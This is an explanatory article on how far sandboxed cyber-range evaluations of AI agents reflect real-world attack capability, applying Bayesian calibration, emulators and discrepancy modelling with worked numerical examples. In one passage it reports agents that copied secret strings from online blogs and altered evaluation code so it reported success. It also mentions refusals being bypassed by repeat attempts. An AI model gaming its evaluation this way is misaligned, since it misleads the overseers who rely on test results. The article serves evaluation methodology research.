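# Simulator discrepancy in sandboxed evaluations of dangerous AI capabilities

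## Sandbox tests of dangerous capabilities and what they leave out

Developers and governments run dangerous capability evaluations to learn whether advanced AI systems could cause serious harm, for example by breaking into computer networks. These evaluations now usually test AI agents. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a system that can plan and act in complex environments to achieve goals with limited human input. An agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, which is made up of the tools the model can call, the prompts that instruct it, and the loop that returns the result of each action to the model before it takes the next.

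Evaluators run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that records what the agent does. A cyber range is a sandbox that imitates a computer network, built for practising or testing attack and defence. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, has experts build its ranges from simulated hosts, services and vulnerabilities. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), each range is a chain of attack steps that starts with the attacker already having access to the network. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 hosts and 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it.

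This work is best kept away from real machines because breaking into a stranger's network is illegal, and an agent with working attack tools may do things its testers never asked for. Testers also sometimes reduce or disable the model's safeguards to see the full extent of what it can do. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) advises such testers to limit the agent's permissions and rehearse emergency shutdowns, and warns them against relying on prompts or built-in safeguards alone. Isolation also helps measurement, because the evaluator can restore the same network before every run and knows exactly what counts as success.

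Companies and governments rely partly on such evaluations when they decide about releases, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review guided by over 100 experts. Several developers have adopted if-then commitments, policies under which they apply a stated safeguard if a model reaches a stated capability threshold. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes how, in August, internal tests and expert assessments left the company unable to rule out that its forthcoming model Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold for cyberattack. OpenAI paused internal activities with the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. The model was then classified as Critical, which required additional safeguards before release, as SecurityWeek reported. After a later version,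 GPT-6.2 Astra, solved AISI's hardest range in all 12 runs, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience, as Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

### The number a claim is about

All these decisions concern the world outside the sandbox. A claim's deployment quantity is the real-world number it is about, such as an agent's success rate against a stated class of real networks. "This model can hack companies" is too vague to check because it doesn't specify such a number. A checkable claim has to specify the model, tools, budget, safeguards and targets, because changing any of these can change the result.

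Kirgis and colleagues report that adding missing tools frequently improves performance by more than 10%. The number of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) allowed per attempt matters as much. AISI gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and reports in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026) that the model's progress was still rising at that limit.

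What a model can do with its safeguards disabled can differ from what an attacker can get from the deployed version. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards disabled and states in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the results do not reflect public deployment. The publicly deployed version of GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's own jailbreak tests for cyber misuse, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A refusal rate cannot be converted directly into a rate of failed attacks, because an attacker can ask again. DeepSeek V4-Pro, whose weights are freely downloadable, occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but a small number of repeat attempts got past the refusals.

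A capability claim also needs to specify its targets. OpenAI defines its Critical threshold in terms of "hardened" real-world systems, which are the right kind of target, but it gives no success rate or budget. A complete claim might be that, with safeguards off, a named scaffold and 100 million tokens per attempt, the model takes full control of at least 40% of company networks that have fewer than 50 machines and no security staff, starting from one stolen password.

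Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, reach a similar view in their work on ordinary benchmarks. They compare a test score to a wind tunnel measurement, which holds under the tunnel's conditions but may not hold under others. They argue that before reporting a score, evaluators should state whether they are evaluating the model or the whole agent, and which components they held fixed. That is enough to rank systems, but a claim about danger must also specify the class of real targets and whether the agent has been instructed to attack. On this last point, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes ability from propensity, since proof that a system can complete a task is weak evidence about when it will attempt it.

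### Sampling error and discrepancy

Suppose evaluators run an agent 12 times on one cyber range and it succeeds every time. If the runs are independent and the agent's true success rate on that range is p, the chance of 12 successes is p¹². That chance is 5% when p is about 0.78 and smaller when p is lower, so 0.78 is the one-sided 95% lower bound on p. If the agent instead fails all 12 runs, the chance of that result is (1 − p)¹², which is 5% when p is about 0.22, so 0.22 is the one-sided 95% upper bound.

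This kind of uncertainty is sampling error, and more runs reduce it. With 120 successes in 120 runs, the lower bound rises to about 0.975.

Suppose the successful agent's true success rate is 95% in the range and 30% against the real networks that the claim is about. It would have a better than even chance of succeeding in all 12 runs. A thousand more runs in the range would let the evaluators estimate the 95% to within a percentage point or two, but would tell them nothing more about the 30%. The 65-point gap is discrepancy, the systematic difference between reality and a simulator (here, the sandbox) that remains even at the simulator's best settings. Another agent might succeed 95% of the time in the range and 90% of the time against real networks, and no number of runs in the range would distinguish it from the first.

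A sandbox test can also underestimate the risk. An agent without a debugger might succeed in 2% of sandbox runs, and so usually score 0 out of 12, while a criminal who gives the agent a debugger might get in 60% of the time. The upper bound of 0.22 on the success rate is then correct for the sandbox but far too low for the criminal.

Even the count of 12 is somewhat suspect, because 12 runs on one range sample the agent's random variation 12 times but only one network. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, make the general point that a score on a test set supports statistical predictions about other tasks from the same set, but that real-world tasks do not come from a test set.

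### How a sandbox differs from deployment, and in which direction

Bengio and colleagues call the difference between performance in pre-deployment tests and performance in the real world an "evaluation gap". They say it arises because many benchmarks fail to measure the capability they are meant to measure, scores do not reliably predict behaviour in use, and testing before release cannot anticipate every later failure. As evidence that scores can be poor predictors, they cite a study of language models that developers had tuned to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. That finding concerns chatbots, and the general description of the gap does not establish how large it is for a cyber range or whether tests there overstate or understate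 real-world performance.

A finer breakdown comes by way of robotics, where engineers have long trained controllers in simulation and then seen them do worse on real machines. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, carry the robotics account over to agents built on language models. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of acting step by step. The agent receives an observation and takes an action; the environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action (the transition); a reward records how well things are going. For an agent π they define the gap as

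G(π) = ψ_s(π) − ψ_r(π),

where ψ_s is the agent's score in simulation and ψ_r the same score in reality. A positive G means that the agent does better in the sandbox than outside it. (Statisticians usually subtract the other way round, so a positive G is a negative discrepancy.) Each of the four elements is a channel through which a gap can arise. The table applies the scheme to cyber sandboxes and adds a group for differences in the agent itself.

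| Channel | How a sandbox may differ from deployment | Success in the sandbox comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | A small, tidy network with little irrelevant material | too high |
| Observation | Published solutions within reach of a web search | too high |
| Observation | Signs that a test is under way | too high or too low |
| Action | Missing or faulty tools | too low |
| Transition | No defenders and no defensive software | too high |
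| Transition | Planted flaws, and a start inside the network | too high |
| Transition | Servers and tools that never time out | too high |
| Reward | No penalty for setting off an alarm | too high |
| Reward | Loopholes in the scoring | too high |
| Reward | Faulty or over-strict grading | too low |
| The agent itself | Poor prompts or a weak scaffold | too low |
| The agent itself | A short budget of tokens or time | too low |
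| The agent itself | Refusals that the grader counts as failures | too low |

Some of these entries fit their channel loosely. Planted flaws, for example, are facts about the starting state, but they are listed under transition because an exploit that would have no effect on a patched server moves the agent forward on a vulnerable one.

By reading agents' logs, Kirgis and colleagues collected documented cases of several of these problems, which pass-or-fail results alone would have hidden. Some agents in hacking challenges had found online blogs containing the secret strings they were meant to extract, and others had altered the evaluation code so that it reported success. In the other direction, a scoring bug in one benchmark led to a 16% underestimate of the performance of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

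Evaluators have begun to remove individual biases. AISI's Zero Energy range has no intentionally planted route to compromise. The testing company Irregular goes further in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* and sets agents against real software and hardware. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) adds AI defenders that monitor the network and respond during the attack. Each change addresses only one or two rows of the table.

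The size of the discrepancy also depends on which model is being tested. Liu and colleagues give an example from ordinary tool use, where a model has to turn a user's request into a correctly formatted command. When the requests changed from English to Chinese, GPT-5's error rate rose from 13.5% to 28.5%, while that of Qwen3-Next-80B, a Chinese open-weight model, rose from 5.5% to 46.5%. The models often understood the request and chose the right tool, but filled in values in the wrong language. A correction based on one model's results would have been badly wrong for the other, which suggests that evaluators may not be able to measure a sandbox's discrepancy once and reuse it for other models.

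The formula for G(π) has a limitation for present purposes: it follows one agent into two environments, and real attackers need not use the evaluators' agent. With better prompts or ten times the tokens they run a different agent, π′, on the same model. The number of interest is then

ψ_r(π′) = ψ_s(π) − G(π) + [ψ_r(π′) − ψ_r(π)].

The term −G(π) subtracts whatever the easier environment added to the score. The bracket adds back what weak elicitation (drawing out a model's best performance) missed. In a range with no defenders and a modest scaffold, G(π) and the bracket are probably both positive, so the two corrections have opposite signs, and the sandbox score alone doesn't show which is larger.

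### Lower bounds and upper bounds

Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations can establish lower bounds on an AI system's capabilities but not upper bounds. The reason is largely logical. One working combination of scaffold, prompt and budget is enough to show that a system can do a task, but showing that it can't would require ruling out every combination anyone might try, including those invented after the test.

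In their example, which is now dated, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the vulnerabilities in a benchmark of buffer overflows, a common memory error in software. With a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. An evaluator who had tested 12 of those tasks, drawn at random, under the first scaffold would more likely than not have seen no successes, and would then have reported an upper bound of 22% on the success rate.

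Failures are also hard to interpret. Claude Mythos Preview did not complete an AISI range built around industrial control equipment, but it got stuck in the range's ordinary IT sections, so AISI declined to conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems.

A success in the range sets a lower bound on a model's capability only if it is genuine, rather than copied from a blog, for example, and the bound applies only to targets no harder than the range. AISI accordingly describes Mythos Preview as "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems once someone has gained access to the network, and adds that it cannot say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones. A perfect score in an undefended range therefore firmly establishes only a minimum capability, which is less alarming than most readers will assume.

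An upper bound is possible in principle. If a sandbox were easier than the real targets in every respect, and if evaluators could elicit at least as much capability from the model as any attacker, then a result of 0 of 12 would also cap the success rate outside the sandbox at 0.22, with the same 95% confidence. Every "too low" row in the table would have to be empty. Barnett and Thiergart allow that evaluators might elicit at least as much as human attackers could, given advantages that attackers lack, such as versions of the model without safety training or the chance to train it specifically for the dangerous task. Those advantages last only while nobody steals or publishes the model's weights, and there is no principled method for telling whether elicitation has reached its limit. The elicitation condition is harder to meet for an AI system acting on its own, because it might use abilities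 that no human evaluator had managed to elicit.

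## The statistical model of an imperfect simulator

The sim-to-real gap G(π) is one number for one agent and one pair of environments. A sandbox may be very inaccurate for large, well-patched networks but accurate for small, neglected ones, so one correction won't work for both. Statisticians who work with simulators of physical systems treat the gap as an unknown function of the conditions and estimate it from real observations. *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (Kennedy and O'Hagan, 2001) introduced their standard method and applied it to measurements from a radiation release at Tomsk, Russia, and to a simulated nuclear accident.

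### Simulator, discrepancy and noise

Kennedy and O'Hagan write each real observation y as a sum of three terms:

y = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε.

Here x stands for the conditions of the observation, which experimenters can set or record in reality and can also enter into the simulator. The simulator also needs values for the calibration parameters, θ, which nobody can control or measure directly in the field. Statistical calibration means fitting these parameters to real data. (Forecasters use "calibration" differently, for the agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies.) The term η(x, θ) is the simulator's output under conditions x when θ has its best value, and δ(x) is the discrepancy, which can now vary with the conditions. The noise ε varies between observations and averages zero.

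The first two terms sum to the real process without its noise, ζ(x) = η(x, θ) + δ(x), which is usually what people want to predict. The original paper also multiplied η by an unknown constant ρ, but most later researchers set ρ to 1, according to Sung and Tuo in *A review on computer model calibration*.

*Calibration and Sensitivity*, a chapter of Gramacy's textbook on these methods, works through an example. Derek Bingham and Jason Loeppky dropped a wiffle ball, a light plastic ball full of holes, three times from each of 21 heights and timed the falls. The simulator is the school formula t = √(2h/g). The height h is x, and the acceleration due to gravity g is θ, because Gramacy assumes its exact local value is unknown. The formula leaves out air resistance, which matters more the faster the ball moves, so no single value of g fits every height. The misfit that remains at the best g is δ(h).

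Kennedy and O'Hagan list six reasons why a prediction made with a simulator can go wrong. The table pairs each one with an example from the falling ball.

| Source of uncertainty | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter uncertainty | Nobody knows the right value of θ | The exact strength of local gravity |
| Model inadequacy | The simulator is wrong even at the right θ | The missing air resistance |
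| Residual variability | Reality varies under the same recorded conditions | A draught that slows one drop and not the next |
| Parametric variability | Some of the conditions vary or remain unspecified | A prediction for a drop from "about three metres" |
| Observation error | Instruments and people mismeasure | A late press of the stopwatch |
| Code uncertainty | Nobody has run the simulator at the settings in question | A height and gravity that no run has covered |

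Model inadequacy is the discrepancy δ(x), and ε includes both residual variability and observation error. Code uncertainty is a serious problem for simulators that take hours per run, but hardly applies to a formula simple enough to evaluate on a pocket calculator.

### Emulators

A thorough study of which inputs matter can require millions of simulator runs (O'Hagan, 2004, *Bayesian Analysis of Computer Code Outputs*). Even at one second per run, a million runs take 11.5 days. Statisticians therefore run the simulator a modest number of times and fit an emulator to the results. An emulator is a fast statistical approximation of the simulator that includes a measure of its own uncertainty.

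O'Hagan sets two requirements for an emulator. At settings where someone has already run the simulator, it should return the known output with no uncertainty. Everywhere else, it should give a plausible value and a realistic range around it. An ordinary regression line fails the first requirement because it generally misses the known points. In O'Hagan's experience, neural networks typically fail the second because they understate how differently the simulator might behave between those points. Two decades later, *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (Collins, Huerta and colleagues, 2026) still leaves neural networks aside, partly because their uncertainty estimates are often less reliable than those of the alternatives.

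The first step is to choose the input settings for the simulator runs. Well-spread settings are more informative than random ones. A common choice is the Latin hypercube, which divides each input's range into as many slices as there are runs and puts exactly one run in each slice. O'Hagan's method is to generate 100 of these designs at random and keep the one whose closest pair of points is farthest apart.

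The usual emulator is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Under a Gaussian process, the outputs at any finite list of inputs have a joint normal distribution. The statistician specifies a mean function m(x), often just a constant, and a covariance function k(x, x′), which sets how closely the outputs at two inputs move together. A popular covariance function is

k(x, x′) = s² exp(−Σⱼ γⱼ (xⱼ − x′ⱼ)²).

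Here s² is the variance before any runs, and γⱼ controls how quickly the output can change along input j. Inputs close together have highly correlated outputs, so a run at one setting gives information about nearby settings.

After n runs with outputs y, the emulator's prediction at a new input x\* is normal, with

mean = m(x\*) + k\*ᵀ K⁻¹ (y − m),

variance = k(x\*, x\*) − k\*ᵀ K⁻¹ k\*.

K is the n × n matrix of covariances between the existing runs, the vector m holds the prior means at those runs, and k\* lists the covariances between the new input and each run. The mean starts from the prior mean and shifts towards the results of nearby runs. The variance starts from its prior value, s², and shrinks according to how much the runs reduce the uncertainty. It is zero at any input that has already been run and approaches s² far from all the runs.

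The outputs y appear in the formula for the mean but not in the formula for the variance. Once the statistician has fixed the covariance function, the uncertainty depends only on which inputs were run, and surprising outputs don't increase it. If the emulator assumes the simulator is smoother than it is, its predicted ranges will therefore be too narrow. In practice, statisticians estimate the smoothness from the runs, then make a few new runs and check that the outputs fall inside the predicted ranges about as often as they should.

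O'Hagan shows how an emulator reduces the number of simulator runs needed, using the function f(x) = x + 3 sin(x/2) in place of a slow simulator. The goal is to estimate the function's average output when x is normally distributed with mean 3.5 and standard deviation 1.2. The true average is 5.966. An emulator built from only three runs gives 5.958, with a standard deviation of 0.051. Averaging three runs at random inputs would give a standard error of 0.657, and it would take about 500 such runs to match the emulator's precision. With 13 evenly spaced runs, the emulator's estimate is within 0.0004 of the true average.

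This function has one input and varies very gently, and O'Hagan admits that the three-run estimate was close by luck. But emulators also save runs on harder problems. In a synthetic example with 15 inputs, an analysis using an emulator took 250 runs, and a standard sampling method would have needed 15,360 to match it. Many simulators respond strongly to only a few of their inputs, and a Gaussian process can identify these by estimating a separate smoothness for each input. An emulator is less accurate when the simulator's output changes abruptly at some threshold, because it smooths out the change and is wrong on both sides.

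### The joint fit and a new prediction

Kennedy and O'Hagan's approach is Bayesian, so it starts with a prior distribution for everything unknown. If the simulator η is too slow to run at will, it has a Gaussian process prior over x and θ. The discrepancy δ has a second, independent Gaussian process prior over x alone. In the ball example, the prior for g is uniform from 6 to 14 metres per second squared.

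Under these assumptions, all the data, simulated and real, follow one joint normal distribution. The covariance between two simulator runs comes from η alone. The covariance between a simulator run and a real observation also comes from η, because both contain it, with θ set to its unknown best value for the real observation. The covariance between two real observations is that of η plus that of δ, and the variance of each real observation also includes the noise variance σ². The statistician can then calculate how probable all the data would be for any candidate value of θ.

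Multiplying that probability by the prior gives the posterior distribution, which usually has no simple formula, so a computer explores it with a random walk. At each step the computer proposes a new value of θ. It always moves to the new value if that value has a higher posterior probability than the current one. Otherwise it moves with a probability equal to the new value's posterior probability divided by the current one's. This is the simplest version, in which a proposal from one value to another is as likely as the reverse. After many steps, the values visited form a sample from the posterior.

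Many practitioners work in two stages, fitting the emulator to simulator runs alone and then using the real data to learn θ and δ. *Calibration and Sensitivity* recommends this on practical grounds and cites a 2009 paper by Fei Liu, Bayarri and Berger, in which the real data distorted the emulator during the full joint fit, so that it no longer matched the simulator. For each candidate θ, the two-stage method subtracts the emulator's output from the real observations, fits a Gaussian process to the residuals, and records how well it fits. The best θ is the one whose residuals are most probable under that process, after allowing for the prior, and it may not be the one with the smallest residuals.

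With 21 simulator runs and the 63 timed drops, this procedure estimates g at 7.4, about a quarter below its true value of 9.8. Weaker gravity makes the simulated ball fall more slowly, so the low estimate partly compensates for the missing air resistance. The estimated discrepancy is mostly negative and largest at middle heights, where the lowered g makes the simulated fall too slow. This kind of trade-off between θ and δ need not harm predictions at heights like those tested, but it makes both terms hard to interpret.

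To predict reality at a new x, the statistician adds the simulator's output there to the estimated discrepancy. Sung and Tuo give the formulas for a simulator cheap enough to run anywhere. With θ fixed and a constant prior mean μ for the discrepancy, the prediction of ζ(x) has

mean = η(x, θ) + μ + kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹ r,

variance = τ² − kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹ k.

K now holds the covariances of the discrepancy among the conditions of the real observations, and k holds its covariances between those conditions and the new x. τ² is the discrepancy's prior variance, I is the identity matrix, and r lists the residuals after subtracting μ. These are the emulator formulas with noise added, applied to residuals instead of simulator outputs. If the simulator is slow and an emulator stands in for it, the emulator's variance must be added. Averaging over the posterior for θ adds the uncertainty about θ, and predicting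 a single new observation rather than the underlying process adds σ².

Only real observations can reduce the variance τ², and they reduce it more when their conditions are closer to the new x. The number of simulator runs does not appear in the formula.

Real observations are often scarce even in engineering. *Uncertainty Quantification in Case of Imperfect Models* (Kersting and Kohler, 2020) illustrates a simpler version of the method, without calibration parameters, on a suspension system resembling aircraft landing gear. The data were 100 real drop tests and 500 simulations from each of two computer models. For a second system, a vibrating beam, there were ten real measurements. For data this scarce, the paper describes adding artificial data points with a residual of zero, which pulls the estimated correction towards zero. A Gaussian process with a prior mean of zero has a similar effect.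 This may be reasonable caution for landing gear, but in a sandboxed evaluation it favours accepting the sandbox result with little correction.

### A ladder of simulators

Often the choice is between several simulators of the same system, some crude and cheap, others detailed and slow. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2000), in *Predicting the Output from a Complex Computer Code*, had shown a year earlier how to combine them, with two versions of an oil reservoir simulator as their example. They arrange the simulators in order of detail and link each one to the one below:

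f_t(x) = ρ f_{t−1}(x) + δ_t(x).

Here f_t is the simulator on rung t, and ρ is a scaling factor that can differ from rung to rung. The term δ_t represents what the simulator one rung down misses, and is modeled as a Gaussian process independent of all the simulators on lower rungs. The important assumption is that if we know the output of the simulator one rung down at x, its outputs at other settings tell us nothing more about f_t(x).

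Suppose a fast simulator gives 90, 70 and 50 at three settings and a slow one gives 62, 48 and 34. These results fit ρ = 0.7 with δ_t constant at −1. If the fast simulator then gives 80 at a fourth setting, the prediction for the slow one is 55. The prediction's variance is ρ² times the variance from the fast simulator plus the variance of δ_t. Many runs of the fast simulator reduce the first term, but only runs of the slow one reduce the second. When the two simulators' results are only weakly related, ρ is close to zero and the fast runs barely improve the prediction.

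A series of cyber evaluations might start with single hacking challenges, move to undefended ranges, and end with ranges that contain active defenders or real hardware. If scores on the simpler evaluations track scores on the more detailed ones, evaluators could run the expensive ranges sparingly. However, this comparison doesn't cover the difference between the most detailed simulator and real networks. That difference is the discrepancy term δ(x) in the 2001 model, and estimating it requires real data.

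### The model applied to a cyber range

The following mapping is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let x be the size of a network and how thoroughly its owner has patched it. Let θ be the detection rate, the chance that the range's simulated defender notices any one of the attacker's actions. Evaluators can set this rate in the range, but hardly anyone knows it for real networks. The agent's success rate in a range with those values is η(x, θ). The real observations come from authorised tests, in which owners let evaluators run the agent against their networks. The sum η + δ is the real success rate at x. The deployment quantity is the average of that sum over the networks the claim is about, so a claim about "small companies" also requires a distribution of sizes and patch levels.

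Suppose the evaluators want the success rate on networks of 50 machines, with patch level and θ held fixed. They have built ranges of 30 and 70 machines and run the agent on them often enough to establish success rates of 88% and 70%. They have also tested it on 25 real networks of each size, and it succeeded on 12 of the smaller networks (48%) and 10 of the larger ones (40%). The residuals are −40 and −30 percentage points, each with a sampling error of about 10 points.

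In their priors, the range success rate has a standard deviation of 20 points, and the discrepancy has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 25 points. They assume the correlation between two network sizes falls as exp(−d/80), where d is the difference in the number of machines. The table shows the standard deviation of each part of the prediction at 50 machines as they build more ranges.

| Sizes of range built | Emulator | Discrepancy | Combined |
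|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 70 | 9.9 | 14.0 | 17.1 |
| 30, 40, 60, 70 | 7.1 | 14.0 | 15.7 |
| 30, 40, 45, 55, 60, 70 | 5.0 | 14.0 | 14.9 |
| 30, 40, 45, 50, 55, 60, 70 | 0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |

The combined figure is the square root of the sum of the squares. Once there is a range of exactly 50 machines, the emulator adds no uncertainty, and building a thousand more ranges would not reduce the 14 points. Testing the agent on 25 real networks of 50 machines would reduce them to about 8.

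If the agent succeeds 79% of the time in the 50-machine range, the estimated discrepancy of −31 points lowers the prediction for real networks to 48%, with a 95% interval from about 21% to 76%. That interval is much wider than the range results alone would suggest, but it is still too narrow because it treats the priors as certain. If the correlation fell off as exp(−d/20) instead, the estimated discrepancy would shrink to −20 points and its standard deviation would grow to 22. The same data would then give a prediction of 59%, and two residuals are too few to determine which assumption is right.

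#### Binary outcomes

The calculation treats success rates as normally distributed, which is tolerable near 50% but breaks down near 0% or 100%, where a normal distribution gives noticeable probability to impossible rates. Each test ends in either success or failure. *Variational Calibration of Computer Models* (Marmin and Filippone, 2018) leaves the distribution of the observations open in its model, so a statistician can treat each test as a weighted coin toss and put η + δ on the scale of log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. No correction can then push a success rate below 0% or above 100%. On this scale, the effect of a given discrepancy depends on the starting rate. A δ of −2 lowers a success rate of 95% to 72%, and one of 50% to 12%.

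Treating the discrepancy as additive is a strong assumption. A real network might have a defence that stops the agent completely, whatever its score in the range, and no fixed δ on the log-odds scale can describe that. Marmin and Filippone replace the sum with a flexible function of the simulator's output and x. This covers more cases but requires learning more from the same real tests.

#### Random runs

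An agent can succeed on one run and fail on the next in an identical range, so an emulator should not pass exactly through each result. Collins and colleagues describe the usual remedy, which is to add a variance term, called a nugget, for the scatter between runs at the same setting. For success rates, the right nugget depends on the rate. Twelve runs give a standard error of 14 percentage points if the true rate is 50% and 6 points if it is 95%. Statisticians have methods for noise that varies like this, but *Calibration and Sensitivity* notes that calibration with random simulators has been studied far less than calibration with deterministic ones.

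O'Hagan remarks that any random simulator becomes deterministic if its random seed, the number that starts its random choices, counts as an input. That doesn't help much here, because neighbouring seeds give unrelated runs and leave no smooth curve for an emulator to fit. Patch level may cause a similar problem. If a single patch closes the only way into a network, the success rate drops at that patch, and an emulator would smooth the drop into a gentle slope.

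#### One detection rate for every network

Kennedy and O'Hagan assume a single best θ for all x. This assumption suits a physical constant like g better than a defender's detection rate, since a large company with a security team probably notices more than a dental practice does. *On the Bayesian calibration of expensive computer models with input dependent parameters* (Karagiannis, Konomi and Lin, 2018) addresses the same problem in a regional climate model, where the best settings may differ between geographical regions. The method divides the range of x into regions, learns the boundaries from the data, and fits a separate θ in each. For a cyber range, this could mean one detection rate for small networks and another for large ones, but every region would need its own authorised tests.

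#### The agent as part of the system

A cyber range replaces only the network, whereas the formula in the ball example replaces the whole fall. The agent in the range is real, so evaluators have a new η to emulate whenever they test a new model or a better scaffold. They probably have a new δ as well, as the switch from English to Chinese requests suggests.

Evaluators could add features of the agent to x. A token budget is easy to include, because success presumably changes gradually as the budget grows. The identity of the language model is harder to include because it has no natural scale. Evaluators therefore have little basis for specifying how similar a new model is to the last one, which the covariance function requires in order to use residuals from one to predict the discrepancy for the other. As a result, they can learn little about this year's discrepancy from authorised tests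 of last year's agent, and δ returns to its full prior variance with each release.

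## Why discrepancy is hard to learn and harder to extrapolate

Enough authorised tests on real networks would reveal an agent's real success rate, ζ(x). Kennedy and O'Hagan's model treats that rate as the sum η(x, θ) + δ(x), but the tests give no information about how much each term contributes. For any value of θ, setting δ(x) = ζ(x) − η(x, θ) makes the sum equal ζ(x). Different pairs of θ and δ therefore fit the same data equally well, and statisticians call the two confounded.

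In a hypothetical example, evaluators have tested an agent on real networks of 20, 40 and 60 machines, so many times that sampling error is negligible. They have also run it in cyber ranges of the same sizes, but they don't know how often real defenders notice an attacker's actions. They consider 5% and 20% equally likely.

| Machines | Real success | Range success at 5% detection | Discrepancy needed | Range success at 20% detection | Discrepancy needed |
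|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 90% | −40 | 60% | −10 |
| 40 | 44% | 84% | −40 | 54% | −10 |
| 60 | 38% | 78% | −40 | 48% | −10 |

Both explanations fit perfectly. They also give the same corrected prediction, 41%, for a network of 50 machines, where the range gives 81% or 51% depending on the detection rate. For networks of 200 machines, the range gives 60% or 30%. If δ has the same prior as in the earlier cyber range example, with mean zero and a correlation of exp(−d/80), only 17% of the estimated discrepancy carries over from 60 machines to 200, and the corrected predictions are 53% and 28%.

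A Bayesian analysis with a prior standard deviation of 25 points for δ favours the 20% detection rate by about 4.5 to 1, but only because the prior assigns more probability to small discrepancies than to large ones. Perfect tests at every size between 20 and 60 would not change those odds, as long as the two discrepancies stayed at −40 and −10.

Kejzlar, Neufcourt and colleagues (2019) write in *Bayesian averaging of computer models with domain discrepancies* that confounding is not a particular concern when the goal is prediction. That is true at 50 machines, but at 200 the prediction depends on which explanation is right.

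### The simple machine

In 2014 Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan published an example in which the truth is known and the simulator is only slightly wrong. O'Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, presents it with further results. A machine turns effort x into work. The simulator is η(x, θ) = θx, where θ is the machine's efficiency before any losses. In reality friction and other losses take a growing share, and the true process is

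ζ(x) = 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x).

The true θ is 0.65, the slope of this curve at zero effort. The true discrepancy is zero at the origin and reaches −0.43 at x = 4.

The first analysis leaves out the discrepancy and fits a straight line through the origin. The table gives the estimates of θ for data from three ranges of effort, with posterior standard deviations in brackets.

| Observations | x from 0.1 to 2 | x from 0.1 to 4 | x from 2 to 6 |
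|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 31 | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| Unlimited | 0.605 (0) | 0.565 (0) | 0.529 (0) |

More data make the analyst more confident in a wrong estimate. With 91 observations in the last column, the true value is 17 standard deviations from the estimate. Predictions are also wrong, both inside and outside the range of the data. A slope of 0.565 predicts 0.85 units of work at x = 1.5, where the truth is 0.91, and 3.39 at x = 6, where the truth is 3.00. The change in the estimate between columns is at least a warning, since a physical constant shouldn't depend on the range of data used to fit it.

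The second analysis adds a discrepancy term with a vague prior, a zero-mean Gaussian process with no other information. *Physical Parameter Calibration* (Li and Xiong, 2022) quotes the 2014 paper's estimates of θ as 0.535 with 31 observations and 0.533 with 61, for effort between 0.2 and 4. The posterior is much wider than before and no longer concentrates on a wrong value as data accumulate, but it still misses the true value, 0.65. Prediction at x = 1.5 is good and improves with more data. At x = 6 it is tolerable, but more observations below 4 don't improve it, and it gets worse further out. Far from the data, the estimated discrepancy returns to zero, leaving only the fitted simulator, which predicts 10.7 at x = 20, where the true value is 6.5.

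For the third analysis, Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan added some knowledge of machines to the prior. They required δ and its slope to be zero at x = 0, and the slope to be negative at x = 0.5 and x = 1.5. This assumes that losses start at zero and grow with effort. The estimates of θ rose to 0.641 and 0.638.

Recovering θ isn't enough for extrapolation, however. Even with exactly the right value, the simulator alone gives 3.9 at x = 6, which is further from the truth than the straight line fitted without accounting for discrepancy. To predict at x = 6, an analyst also needs to know how losses behave beyond x = 4, and O'Hagan calls supplying such knowledge "seriously challenging". Similarly, evaluators who learned the true detection rate of real defenders still wouldn't know what else their range leaves out.

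### Good predictions from a bad parameter

Tuo and Wu had previously found that the Kennedy-O'Hagan method can give unreasonable values of θ. In *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model* (2017), they prove that its predictions are still consistent within the region the data cover, meaning that they converge to the truth as data accumulate.

When observations have no noise, the Gaussian process passes exactly through the residuals ζ(x) − η(x, θ) at the observed points for any fixed θ, however bad, so adding the simulator back recovers reality at those points. Between them, the error depends on how smooth the residual is and how far apart the points are. Tuo and Wu bound the prediction error by its worst case over every θ the prior allows, and that worst case shrinks to zero as the points fill the region. They extend the result to noisy observations when the simulator takes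 little enough compute to run at will.

The estimate of θ has no such protection. Without noise, and with the covariance function fixed, the posterior weights each θ by its prior times

exp(−½ rᵀ Σ⁻¹ r),

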